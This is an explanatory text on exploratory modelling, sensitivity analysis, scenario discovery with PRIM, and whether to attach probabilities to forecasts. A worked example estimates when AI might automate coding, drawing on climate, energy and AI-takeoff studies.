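A carmaker had to choose between six product programmes, an investment of about a billion dollars. One programme came out best when the company's analysts used the expected value for every input, but supporters of each of the others could describe a plausible future, with different oil prices, exchange rates or customer tastes, in which theirs was better. Bankes's *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* describes how consultants joined the company's separate models of demand, factory capacity and finance and ran them across wide ranges of assumptions. No programme was best under every set of assumptions, but the engineering, marketing and finance staff could now point to the region of the results chart that worried them and discuss it.

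Besides covering every camp's views, as the carmaker's ranges did, a study should cover the futures that matter to the decision. Lempert, Popper and Bankes would ideally include any plausible future that makes at least one of the actions under consideration fail. If the safety team's slowest plan takes three years, it doesn't matter whether a run gives 2040 or 2060, because every plan is ready by either date. Runs that give two, three or four years deserve much more attention.

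When an input could vary by many factors of ten, the modeller should space its values by ratio. For example, estimates of the computation needed for full automation run from about 10²⁹ to 10³⁶ FLOP. If the modeller samples evenly from all the numbers in this range, about 90% of the samples will be above 10³⁵, and the study will hardly test the low estimates.

### Trying rival structures

Wide parameter ranges cannot make up for a structure missing from the model. One of the most important disputes about takeoff is whether a shortage of chips would stop AI from rapidly improving its own algorithms. The answer depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below one, that supply limits how much research can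 be done, however many AI researchers there are. Kwa's equation and Tadepalli's formula both multiply the two inputs together, which fixes the elasticity at exactly one, whatever the exponents.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when algorithms would improve at an explosive rate with no additional chips, once AI could do everything a human AI researcher does. In their model, better algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. The condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity:

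| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software-only explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Here φ determines whether proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve (φ above one) or harder (φ below one). The parameter λ, which is at most one, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, and γ is the weight on computing power. If φ were above one, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so an elasticity below one makes a software-only explosion unlikely.

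To estimate the elasticity, they examined how AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their data were 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing power as the total used for research, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that chips and researchers are easy to swap. When they instead measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

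Both results come from the same trends. Computing power became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution. But the largest models also grew, so a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies responded by shifting only a little towards researchers, as if they needed both researchers and computing power.

Suppose that labour and computing power have equal weight, and that AI multiplies research labour 100-fold while the number of chips stays the same. Total research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but does not rise at all if it is zero.

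Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they applied one reported ratio, from OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant, and they say it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also doubtful, because taking the size of the largest models into account changed the result, which should not have happened if the first measure were right.

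They also describe their results as qualitatively similar in every robustness test, which overstates how robust the first estimate is. When they calculated computing prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is below the threshold of one, but too close to it to tell which side the true value is on. When the elasticity is near one, which side it falls on matters less than the table suggests. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.89, a 100-fold increase in labour still raises research effort about sevenfold, and the ceiling is more than 300-fold. The shortage of chips would eventually limit progress, but perhaps not within the period a safety team cares about.

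In autumn 2026, modellers were still treating computing power for experiments differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes it among several possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets it aside and considers only when AI can replace human thinking. An exploratory study of takeoff should run both kinds of model. A convenient way is to build in a switch that selects the model structure for each run. Pruyt, Auping and colleagues did this in *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong* for rival versions of a model of the 2014 Ebola outbreak. For takeoff, the settings could be elasticities of zero, one and 2.58.

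### Choosing which combinations to run

The simplest method is a full grid, in which the computer runs every combination of the chosen values. Three values for each of the eight parameters in Kwa's model make 6,561 runs, which is easy. Three values for each of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model make about 5.6 million billion runs, which would take about 176,000 years at a thousand runs a second.

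For larger models, the computer has to sample combinations of input values. If an input's range is divided into ten equal slices, ten purely random draws will usually leave three or four of them empty. Latin hypercube sampling draws exactly once from each slice, so even ten runs cover the whole range of every input. It shuffles the order separately for each input so that the values combine in different ways.

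A Latin hypercube covers combinations of inputs less well than individual inputs. In a sample of 1,000 runs, only about one will have three particular inputs all in the top tenth of their ranges. If a plan fails only under that combination, the study could easily miss the failure, so modellers should add runs wherever they suspect a plan might fail. Running only the highest and lowest values of each input can also miss failures, because a model's behaviour can change abruptly between them. In the AI Futures Model this happens when each doubling of research speed starts to take less time than the one before.

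Once the first runs show roughly where problems arise, an optimisation program can search for them directly. *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty* (Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this directed search from open exploration, which samples broadly. One study it cites used directed search to look for the developments that would most damage the competitive position of European container ports. Open exploration gives a better overall picture, but it can miss important trade-offs when a decision has many parts and conflicting goals. The paper reports that combining the two has led to more robust decisions.

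### Runs that contradict the record

Some runs won't match what has already happened, and modelers may be tempted to delete them. Pruyt and colleagues did something similar in their Ebola study. They loosely fitted their runs to the reported data, and their range narrowed as better information arrived. By 4 November 2014, their runs gave between 17,000 and 40,000 cases by the end of the year. The World Health Organization's count at the end of December was about 20,000.

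Runs of an epidemic model can be checked against weekly case counts, which measure the same thing the model calculates. Filtering the runs of an AI timelines or takeoff model against the historical record requires more assumptions. The modeller has to assume that the record is accurate, that it measures the same quantity as the model, and that a run that is wrong about the past will also be wrong about the future. The last assumption fails if the error has a cause that no longer applies. The modeller also has to decide how much error to allow. A strict limit may leave only runs that fit by luck, and a loose one removes very few. The report should give the number of runs before and after filtering, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the filter.

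Runs with implausible outcomes need different treatment from runs that contradict the record. Pruyt and colleagues describe a study of ageing in the Netherlands in which government spending reached practically impossible levels in the most extreme runs. The modellers had left out the new policies a government would adopt along the way, to see what would happen without them. Deleting those runs would have hidden the reason to change policy. Runs that produce very early dates in a model that assumes no slowdown should be kept for the same reason.

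### The worked example

The safety team's model is the AI Futures Project's simple version of its uplift method. If the uplift today is U₀ and the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every D months, then after t months

uplift − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t ÷ D)

Let U* be the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Solving for t gives

months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

With Kokotajlo's median values, this gives the 21 months calculated earlier. The example uses three values of U₀, three of D and two of U*, all but one of them from the project's August 2026 update.

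| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift today, U₀ | 1.2 | Top of the range METR measured |
| | 2 | Kokotajlo's median |
| | 4 | Average in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey |
| Doubling time of the gain, D | 3.5 months | Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction |
| | 5 months | Kokotajlo's median |
| | 10 months | This example's own slow case |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder, U* | 20 | Kokotajlo's median |
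| | 32 | Median result of the full AI Futures Model |

People who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part in METR's study, since taking part could mean working without it. That probably made METR's uplift figures too low, so the example uses the top of METR's range as its lowest uplift. The project expects the true value of U* to be a little below 32, because its full model leaves out the possibility that AI will do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

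The example includes a ten-month doubling time, which is not in the update, for two reasons. Kwa's ranges imply a doubling time of between 5 and 14 months, and the project's Brendan Halstead thinks the uplift trend could slow if AI's judgement and alignment improve more slowly than its technical skill.

Research uplift, unlike coding uplift, depends on a structural assumption about how code combines with the rest of a researcher's work. In a July note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) considers how much more research value someone creates by writing eight times as much code. Suppose code and the other work have equal weight. If they combine by multiplication, as in Kwa's equation, the answer is 2.8 times as much. If they are complements with an elasticity of one half, it is 1.8 times. The example avoids this problem by using coding uplift throughout, but survey respondents may not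 separate coding uplift from research uplift as carefully.

Three values of U₀, three of D and two of U* make 18 combinations, so the team can run them all and check each result with a calculator. The team counts months from August 2026.

Filtering these runs is difficult. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. If the gain (uplift minus 1) had doubled every ten months, an uplift of 4 in April would imply about 2.8 the previous September, so a strict filter would reject that combination. It would also reject an uplift of 4 with a doubling time of 5 or even 3.5 months, because the raw survey figures imply about two months. The project lengthened that to 3.5 because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the April survey, was unusually far ahead of the trend. The surveys are also hard to compare, since the September figure is a median for heavy users of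 Anthropic's coding tool and the April figure is a geometric mean.

METR's November estimate of acceleration at Anthropic, on the other hand, implies under Tadepalli's formula that AI has multiplied research labour 2.6-fold. If so, a coding uplift of 1.2 in August is much too low. Applying both filters strictly would leave at most the six runs that start from an uplift of 2, Kokotajlo's own estimate. The example keeps all 18 because people in the dispute interpret the evidence behind each filter differently.

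In all 18 runs, the gain keeps growing exponentially until the Automated Coder arrives. In the full AI Futures Model, the doubling time shortens along the way, which would bring the dates forward. Neither version includes a plateau, so every run reaches the milestone, in anywhere from nine months to six years. The runs therefore cannot be evidence that it will arrive.

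## Finding which assumptions drive the outcome

The safety team can now compare its 18 runs to see which inputs make the Automated Coder arrive early or late. The table shows each run's arrival time in months after August 2026.

| Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at the Automated Coder | Uplift today 1.2 | Uplift today 2 | Uplift today 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 20 | 23 | 15 | 9 |
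| 3.5 months | 32 | 25 | 17 | 12 |
| 5 months | 20 | 33 | 21 | 13 |
| 5 months | 32 | 36 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 months | 20 | 66 | 42 | 27 |
| 10 months | 32 | 73 | 50 | 34 |

Across the 18 runs, the Automated Coder arrives between May 2027 and September 2032. Suppose the team would be in trouble if it arrived within 24 months, by August 2028. Eight of the runs are early in this sense.

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's inputs affect its output. IMMM-SFA's online guide *Sensitivity Analysis* gives three reasons to do it. A modeller may want to know which input contributes most to the spread of results, which inputs could be fixed without changing the results much, or which input values lead to a particular kind of outcome. No single method is good at all three.

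### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from a central case and changes one input at a time, resetting each before changing the next. The team's central case has an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, which gives 21 months. Changing today's uplift gives 13 or 33 months, changing the doubling time gives 15 or 42, and raising the final uplift to 32 gives 25.

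This takes six runs instead of 18, and it correctly suggests that the doubling time matters most and the final uplift least. However, its results span only 13 to 42 months, while the full grid spans 9 to 73. Adding up the three separate delays still gives only 58 months for the slowest case, not 73. The model multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings, so a longer doubling time adds more time when more doublings remain. With a final uplift of 20, going from a five-month to a ten-month doubling time adds 13 months if today's uplift is 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2.

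Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. If the ranges of three inputs form the sides of a cube, with the central case in the middle, this method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points it reaches lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills 0.25% of the space, so the method misses at least 99.75% of the possible combinations. For the eight parameters of Kwa's model, the ball would fill 1.6%.

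The argument shows that changing one input at a time tests few combinations of inputs, but not that the untested combinations behave differently. If each input simply adds to or subtracts from the result, they behave the same way and the method is enough. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only when several inputs take certain values together. A modeller who changes one input at a time from the central case would never see the explosion.

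The same article says that 96% of sensitivity analyses published in 2014 had this flaw, but that figure is probably too high. It appears to come from a text search for the names of better methods, which misses papers that used them without naming them. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues read 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% changed one input at a time, 41% varied inputs together, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make their method clear. They suggest that changing one input at a time is popular partly because the results are easy to interpret, since any change in the output must come from the input that moved, and partly because varying everything together may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results.

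Changing one input is still a good way to find mistakes. The 15-nanosecond test of the *AI 2027* model exposed the problem with its curve by changing only the starting horizon. The method is much less reliable for ranking inputs. In Kokotajlo's tests of the AI Futures Model, the effect of switching to a plain exponential depended heavily on the doubling time.

### Dividing up the variance

A better way to rank inputs is to vary them all together and calculate how much of the spread each one accounts for. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order Sobol index of an input *x* is

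S = V(E(y | x)) ÷ V(y)

Here y is the output, E(y | x) is its average when *x* has a particular value and the other inputs vary, and V is the variance. Saltelli and colleagues explain the index as the fraction by which the variance of y would fall, on average, if *x* were held constant.

The team can work this out from its table. The six runs with a doubling time of 3.5 months have an average arrival time of 17 months. The averages for the five-month and ten-month runs are 24 and 48 months. The variance of these three averages is 181, and the variance of all 18 results is 305, so the doubling time alone accounts for about 60% of the variance. The next table shows the same calculation for the other inputs and for two changes to the analysis. Its last row shows the remaining variance, which comes from inputs acting in combination.

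| Source of variance | All 18 runs | Without the ten-month doubling time | Output is only "within 24 months" or "later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 60% | 21% | 48% |
| Uplift today | 32% | 73% | 18% |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Combinations of inputs | 7% | 2% | 30% |

The ranking of inputs depends on the range chosen for each. In this example, the doubling time ranks first only because its range includes a slow case of ten months. Without that case, today's uplift accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. A finding that one input drives 60% of the uncertainty therefore depends partly on the modeller's judgement about how wide each range should be.

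Variance also includes differences that wouldn't matter to the team, such as 66 versus 73 months, since either would leave plenty of time. The last column covers only whether the Automated Coder arrives within 24 months. For that outcome, combinations of inputs account for 30% of the variance instead of 7%, so looking at inputs separately is less helpful. For example, a fast doubling time can make up for a low uplift today.

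A related measure, the total-order index, is an input's own share plus everything it contributes in combination with other inputs. If the total is close to zero, the modeller can usually fix that input and do fewer runs. The final uplift has a total of only 2% in the full grid, so the choice between 20 and 32 barely affects the spread of dates. That choice still changes the answer to the 24-month question for two of the nine pairs of other values. One of these is the central pair, where it moves the arrival from 21 months to 25, so the choice matters to someone who trusts Kokotajlo's median values.

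The index is simple to interpret only when the inputs are independent, and some inputs of the AI Futures Model are linked. The safety team's inputs may be linked too, since its highest uplift and shortest doubling time both come from Anthropic's staff surveys. The calculation also fails if some runs never reach the milestone, as on titotal's curve that stops at ten hours, because those runs have no arrival time to include.

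Testing larger models takes a computer and a carefully chosen sample of input combinations. The usual number of runs is a base sample of perhaps a thousand multiplied by the number of inputs plus two. For the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, that is 35,000 runs, far fewer than the millions of billions in a full grid.

### Searching for the combination that matters

In scenario discovery, the modeller marks the runs of interest, such as the eight that arrive within 24 months, and looks for a simple rule about the inputs that picks them out. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 2000s for people who could not agree on which future was most likely (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*).

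Most studies use the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every run, then repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of interesting runs. It is "patient" because each slice is small, often 5% or 10% of the remaining runs, so one bad cut does little damage. The modeller then picks one box from the sequence.

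Modellers choose a box partly by its coverage, which is the share of all interesting runs that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of runs inside it that are interesting. Shrinking the box usually raises density and lowers coverage. Modellers also prefer boxes that limit only a few inputs, because the resulting rule is easier to remember.

With only two or three values per input, the team's slices are thicker than PRIM's would normally be, but anyone can follow the steps by hand:

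| Step | Runs left | Early runs left | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with every run | 18 | 8 | 100% | 44% |
| Remove the ten-month doubling time | 12 | 8 | 100% | 67% |
| Remove an uplift today of 1.2 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| Remove a final uplift of 32 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 100% |

At the first step, PRIM could have cut the lowest uplift, but that would have raised the density to only 58%, compared with 67% for cutting the slowest doubling time. The last step is a tie, because removing the runs with an uplift today of 2 or those with a doubling time of five months would also leave four runs, all early.

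The third row is probably the most useful. Under its rule, the Automated Coder arrives within 24 months if uplift today is at least 2 and the gain doubles at least every five months. The rule captures seven of the eight early runs and wrongly includes one late run, so coverage and density are both 7/8. It does not use the final uplift, so two people who disagree about whether that should be 20 or 32 can use the same rule.

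The rule misclassifies two runs, one that arrives at 23 months and one that arrives just before 25, both close to the cut-off. If the team moved the cut-off to 25 months, the box would contain only early runs. If it moved the cut-off to 36 months, a simpler rule would work better. A doubling time of five months or less, whatever the uplift today, would capture 11 of the 13 early runs and wrongly include only one late run.

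### An energy study with 882 runs

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery in 2010 on a proposal that renewable sources should supply 25% of American electricity and motor fuel by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions the policy would become unacceptably expensive. They took an existing simulation of the policy's costs and emissions, chose ranges for nine uncertain inputs, and used a Latin hypercube to pick 882 combinations, as Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen describe in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (2016). The inputs included the cost of making biofuel, the yield from each ton of plant material, changes in the oil supply, and drivers' response to higher fuel prices.

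EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search on the same data. The policy was too expensive in 89 of the 882 runs, or about 10%. PRIM's most selective box contained 45 runs, all too expensive, but it missed about half of the expensive runs and required limits on six inputs.

A larger box with limits on four inputs captured 75% of the expensive runs with a density of 77%. The analyst then ran PRIM again on ten random resamples of the data. Three of the limits came back every time. The fourth, on the cost of fuel from woody plants and grasses, came back nine times, but a statistical test suggested that a limit would look this useful by luck about 16% of the time. Dropping it left a rule with three conditions:

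| Input | Range in the study | Condition for high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | Below about 756 million tons |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | Between −0.42 and −0.2 |
| Price of backup biomass | $90 to $200 per ton | Above about $150 per ton |

The policy usually becomes too expensive when cheap plant material is scarce, the alternative is costly and drivers keep buying almost as much fuel when its price rises. The box defined by these conditions contains 95 runs, 68 of them too expensive. That is 72% of the runs in the box (its density) and 76% of all the runs that were too expensive (its coverage). The rule does not include the future oil supply or biofuel yields, so people who disagreed about those did not need to settle the disagreement for this purpose.

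The rule leaves 21 expensive runs unexplained. The analyst used PRIM to search the remaining 787 runs for a second box but found none good enough. More than a quarter of the runs inside the first box were affordable. A policymaker could use the three conditions as warning signs, but they don't guarantee high costs when they hold or low costs when they don't.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also describe 286 runs of a world-economy model, which Rozenberg and colleagues sorted into five standard types of climate future. PRIM isolated one type well, finding a box of 24 runs that included nearly all the runs of that type. It did worse on another, where its box included only 13 of the 28 runs of that type, along with 19 runs of other types.

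### Where PRIM goes wrong

PRIM limits each input separately, so the sides of its boxes can't slant or curve, though the boundary around the runs of interest may do either. In the safety team's model, the true boundary is a curve along which the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings equals 24 months, and a box can only approximate it. Ter Horst and colleagues expect PRIM to struggle even with a tilted rectangle. They tested a method that can draw slanted boundaries, but it did no better overall, and its rules are harder to explain because each one combines several inputs.

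A study of AI takeoff that used a three-way switch for the elasticity of substitution would have another problem. The smallest slice PRIM can cut from the switch is one setting, about a third of the runs, while it can cut 5% from a continuous input. A bigger cut can raise the density of interesting runs more just because it is bigger, so PRIM may throw away a whole model structure, along with many interesting runs, when several small cuts would have worked better.

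Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend dividing the gain in density by the number of runs removed. They tested this criterion on 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 uncertain inputs, several of which were switches. It produced boxes with better coverage and density than the old criterion did. When all the inputs were continuous, as in the biofuel study, the two criteria gave almost the same results.

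PRIM also chooses the best cut at each step without looking ahead, so an early choice can lead it away from the best box. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, propose repeating the search on many randomly altered versions of the data. If the interesting runs form two separate groups, PRIM may put one large box around both and include many uninteresting runs between them. Another algorithm, CART, splits the runs into a tree of smaller groups and can handle this case better, but it often produces too many groups to remember. It produced eight on the biofuel data.

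### Changing the shape of the growth

So far, every run has assumed that the gain keeps doubling at the same pace. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, the first takes D months, the next D × r, and the next D × r². Adding these up for n doublings gives

months to Automated Coder = D × (rⁿ − 1) ÷ (r − 1)

The *AI 2027* model assumed that time horizons could speed up, with r = 0.9. An r of 1.2 represents Halstead's opposite worry that the uplift trend could slow. The team can rerun all 18 combinations for each value.

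| | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case: 2, 5 months, 20 | 18 months | 21 months | 29 months |
| Slow case: 1.2, 10 months, 20 | 50 months | 66 months | 116 months |
| Shortest and longest of the 18 runs | 9 and 54 months | 9 and 73 months | 11 and 138 months |
| Runs within 24 months | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Coverage of the team's rule | 8/10 | 7/8 | 5/5 |
| Density of the team's rule | 8/8 | 7/8 | 5/8 |

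The shape matters most to people who think AI is not yet helping much, such as those who believe METR's lower figures. The slow case has between six and seven doublings to go, so a small change in each one adds up and moves the arrival date by five and a half years. With a starting uplift of 4 and a five-month doubling time, the date moves by only three months, so someone who believes the highest survey figures can mostly ignore the shape.

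The rule about uplift and doubling time holds up fairly well. Across all 54 runs, it selects 20 of the 23 that arrive early (its coverage), and 20 of the 24 runs it selects arrive early (its density). But if doublings get slower, three of the eight runs it selects arrive late, and the team would need a stricter rule. All 12 runs with an uplift of 4 today and a doubling time of five months or less arrive early.

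The opposite conclusion, that a ten-month doubling time always gives the team more than 24 months, also holds in all 54 runs, but one run arrives at only 24.5 months. If the team tests the conclusion by setting r to 0.8, which makes each doubling 20% shorter than the last, that run arrives at 22 months. This is an extreme assumption, although titotal considered one for time horizons, so the team should either explain why it rejects that value or stop saying "always".

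### Why eight out of 18 is not a probability

Eight of the 18 runs (44%) produce an early arrival, but this gives the team no reason to say that the chance of one is 44%. Counting the runs treats every combination of values as equally probable, and the team chose its values to cover what informed people believe, without trying to include likely values more often than unlikely ones.

The percentage of early runs depends on which values the team tests. Without the ten-month doubling time, eight of the remaining 12 runs are early (67%). If the team adds a doubling time of seven months, ten of 24 are early (42%). Changing r to 1.2 gives 28%. None of these changes adds evidence about AI. Density has the same weakness, so a density of 7/8 does not mean that the Automated Coder has an 88% chance of arriving early if the two conditions hold.

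Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* that even a large set of runs does not explore every possibility equally, and that reading its distribution as a forecast assumes all runs are equally likely. They also warn about ensembles collected from published studies. In climate research, only the most optimistic models reported ways of meeting the strictest temperature targets, so the collected runs made those targets look cheaper than they would have if every model had been able to report a cost.

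### What to measure next

The runs can still show which measurement would help most. Suppose the team had to guess whether each of the original 18 runs was early or late. Without knowing any inputs, its best strategy would be to guess "late" every time, which would be wrong eight times. Knowing the final uplift would reduce the errors only to seven, knowing today's uplift to six, and knowing the doubling time to four. Knowing both the doubling time and today's uplift would reduce them to two. These counts also depend on the chosen values, but like the variance table, they indicate that measuring the final uplift can wait.

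A single good survey could estimate today's uplift, but the doubling time requires at least two. The team should therefore ask the same people the same questions a few months apart, which Anthropic did not do in its surveys. After five months, the gain will be about 2.7 times as large if it doubles every 3.5 months, twice as large if it doubles every five, and 1.4 times as large if it doubles every ten. People may overstate how much AI helps them, but the ratio between the two results will still be right if they exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time.

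Today's uplift is harder to measure, because that exaggeration fully affects the estimate. METR's study and Anthropic's surveys differ by a factor of 15 or more in the gain they find, so asking more people the same question would not settle much. Timing people on similar tasks with and without AI would be more useful, if the researchers could recruit people who rely on it heavily. A third survey would show whether the doublings are getting longer or shorter, which matters most if the timed tasks show that today's uplift is low.

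## Deciding whether to attach probabilities

The safety team cannot get a probability from its 18 runs alone. It could calculate one by deciding how likely each input value is, multiplying those probabilities for each run, and adding the results for the runs in which the Automated Coder arrives within 24 months. The table does this for three imaginary members of the team, who each treat the inputs as independent and think a final uplift of 20 is as likely as one of 32.

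| | Sceptic | Middle view | Believer in the staff surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of a 3.5-, 5- or 10-month doubling time | 10%, 30%, 60% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Chances of an uplift today of 1.2, 2 or 4 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Resulting chance of arrival within 24 months | 17% | 47% | 80% |

All three use the same equation, so the difference between 17% and 80% comes entirely from the weights. People who plan under deep uncertainty disagree about whether numbers like these help, and climate scientists have argued about it for 25 years.

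### What the number measures

The Automated Coder will arrive only once, so nobody can count how often it arrives early, and a probability of early arrival can only measure how strongly someone believes in it. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, explains how to measure a belief using bets on the football World Cup, and the same method works here. Suppose one ticket pays $10,000 if the Automated Coder arrives by August 2028, and another pays the same if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of them red. Anyone who prefers the first ticket thinks the chance of arrival by that date is above 30%. Changing the number of red balls until the person finds the tickets equally attractive gives their probability.

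If someone's choices are consistent, only one set of probabilities fits them. But someone who trusts the surveys and someone who doubts them can both be consistent while holding different probabilities. According to Cooke, people who observe the same events and update on them will converge under certain mathematical conditions. Without such observations, they have no reason to converge.

Inferring probabilities from people's choices between bets fails for events they can bring about themselves. Cooke would rather bet $10 on a coin toss than on cleaning his cellar next week, but with a million dollars at stake he would bet on the cellar, because he could make sure he cleaned it. The same problem arises when the head of an AI company bets on when the Automated Coder will arrive, since the company could speed it up or delay it.

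Forecasts can also change what people do. *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2004) considers this a largely intractable problem for prediction, but sees promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which hold only under a stated condition. The AI Futures Project similarly makes its forecasts on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

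### Arguments for probabilities

The team has to choose when to start work on its safeguards, and any date is a bet. Waiting a year is a bet that the Automated Coder won't arrive early, or that being unprepared would do little harm. Stating the probabilities would let colleagues challenge the bet.

However, waiting makes sense at any probability below some threshold, so it doesn't imply a specific one. The team may only need to find that threshold and judge whether the probability is above or below it. That is still a judgement about probability, but an easier one than choosing between 40% and 47%.

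Ranges without weights also make remote cases look as important as likely ones. In the team's results, the run that takes 73 months gets as much space as the one that takes 21. Calling a run "plausible" or "unlikely" helps a little, but people cannot reliably combine such words into an overall probability. Cooke's example is a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which expressed high or very high confidence in six statements about climate change, where high confidence meant at least an 80% chance. If each statement has exactly an 80% chance, the chance that all six are true could be anything from zero to 80%, depending on how they are related. Likewise, an AI scenario made of six "likely" steps has a 26% chance if the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance.

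Probabilities also make it possible to measure a forecaster's accuracy. If a forecaster gives many events a 4% chance, people can check whether about 4% of them happened. The word "unlikely" is harder to check because people can disagree afterwards about what it meant.

### Arguments against them

One objection to attaching probabilities is that the inputs are guesses. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) argue in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that probabilities collected from experts may describe the world badly and lead people to put their resources in the wrong place. They also expect decision makers to believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their existing values and priorities, so a company that wants to delay work on safeguards would probably accept the sceptic's 17%.

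Cooke proposes measuring how well experts judge probabilities and using the results to combine their views. This could work for some AI questions. The team could ask several forecasters to predict METR's next time-horizon results and give more weight to those who do well. But skill at predicting the next few months may not carry over to takeoff, where forecasters have to judge how research will work once AI does most of it.

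The form of the model is uncertain too. Lopez and Smith (2011), in *Is probabilistic climate change information required to inform adaptation to climate change?*, point out that probabilities from climate models are sensitive to the structure of the method used to generate them. The safety team's model has the same weakness. With the middle view's weights, the chance of an arrival within 24 months is 47% if the gain keeps doubling at a constant pace, 63% if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 25% if each takes 20% longer. Weighting the three shapes equally gives 45%, which is close to the original 47% and hides how far apart the three results are.

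A smooth probability curve hides this even better because it looks finished. Lempert and colleagues use the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's term "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" for mistaking a probability that only summarises a set of assumptions for a fact about the world. The team's 47% is such a summary, and a reader who takes it for a fact will be too confident in it.

Leaving out probabilities does not remove the guesswork. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the analyst's choice of models, input ranges and strategies to compare. Cooke thinks "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse for not quantifying. People often defend this by citing the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty. Cooke replies that Knight himself equated uncertainty with subjective probability, and wrote before anyone had worked out how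 to measure it.

Modelers sometimes have good reason not to attach probabilities. Cooke's method can elicit a probability from anyone on any question, so getting a number from an expert doesn't show that the expert knows much about the subject.

### What happened in climate science

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, produced with six computer models, and declined to say how likely any of them was. Its report, *Emissions Scenarios*, explained that prediction is impossible when people understand physical and social systems poorly and lack information about the important variables.

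The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 to the scenarios' lack of probabilities. The IPCC (2007) later summarised his argument as being that decision makers will inevitably assign probabilities themselves, without the techniques experts can use to control known biases. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that the models and their inputs were unknown or contested, so experts' probabilities might misrepresent the uncertainty. Nakicenovic then helped Lempert and colleagues develop the case against consensus probabilities. Schneider did not deny that the uncertainty was deep, and the earliest use of the term "deep uncertainty" that Cooke found is in Schneider's 2003 testimony to the US Senate.

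Schneider had a point that people would supply their own probabilities if the IPCC gave none. In 2001, climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming treated all 35 of the scenarios they used as equally likely because the IPCC had not named a most likely one, although it had not said they were equally likely either.

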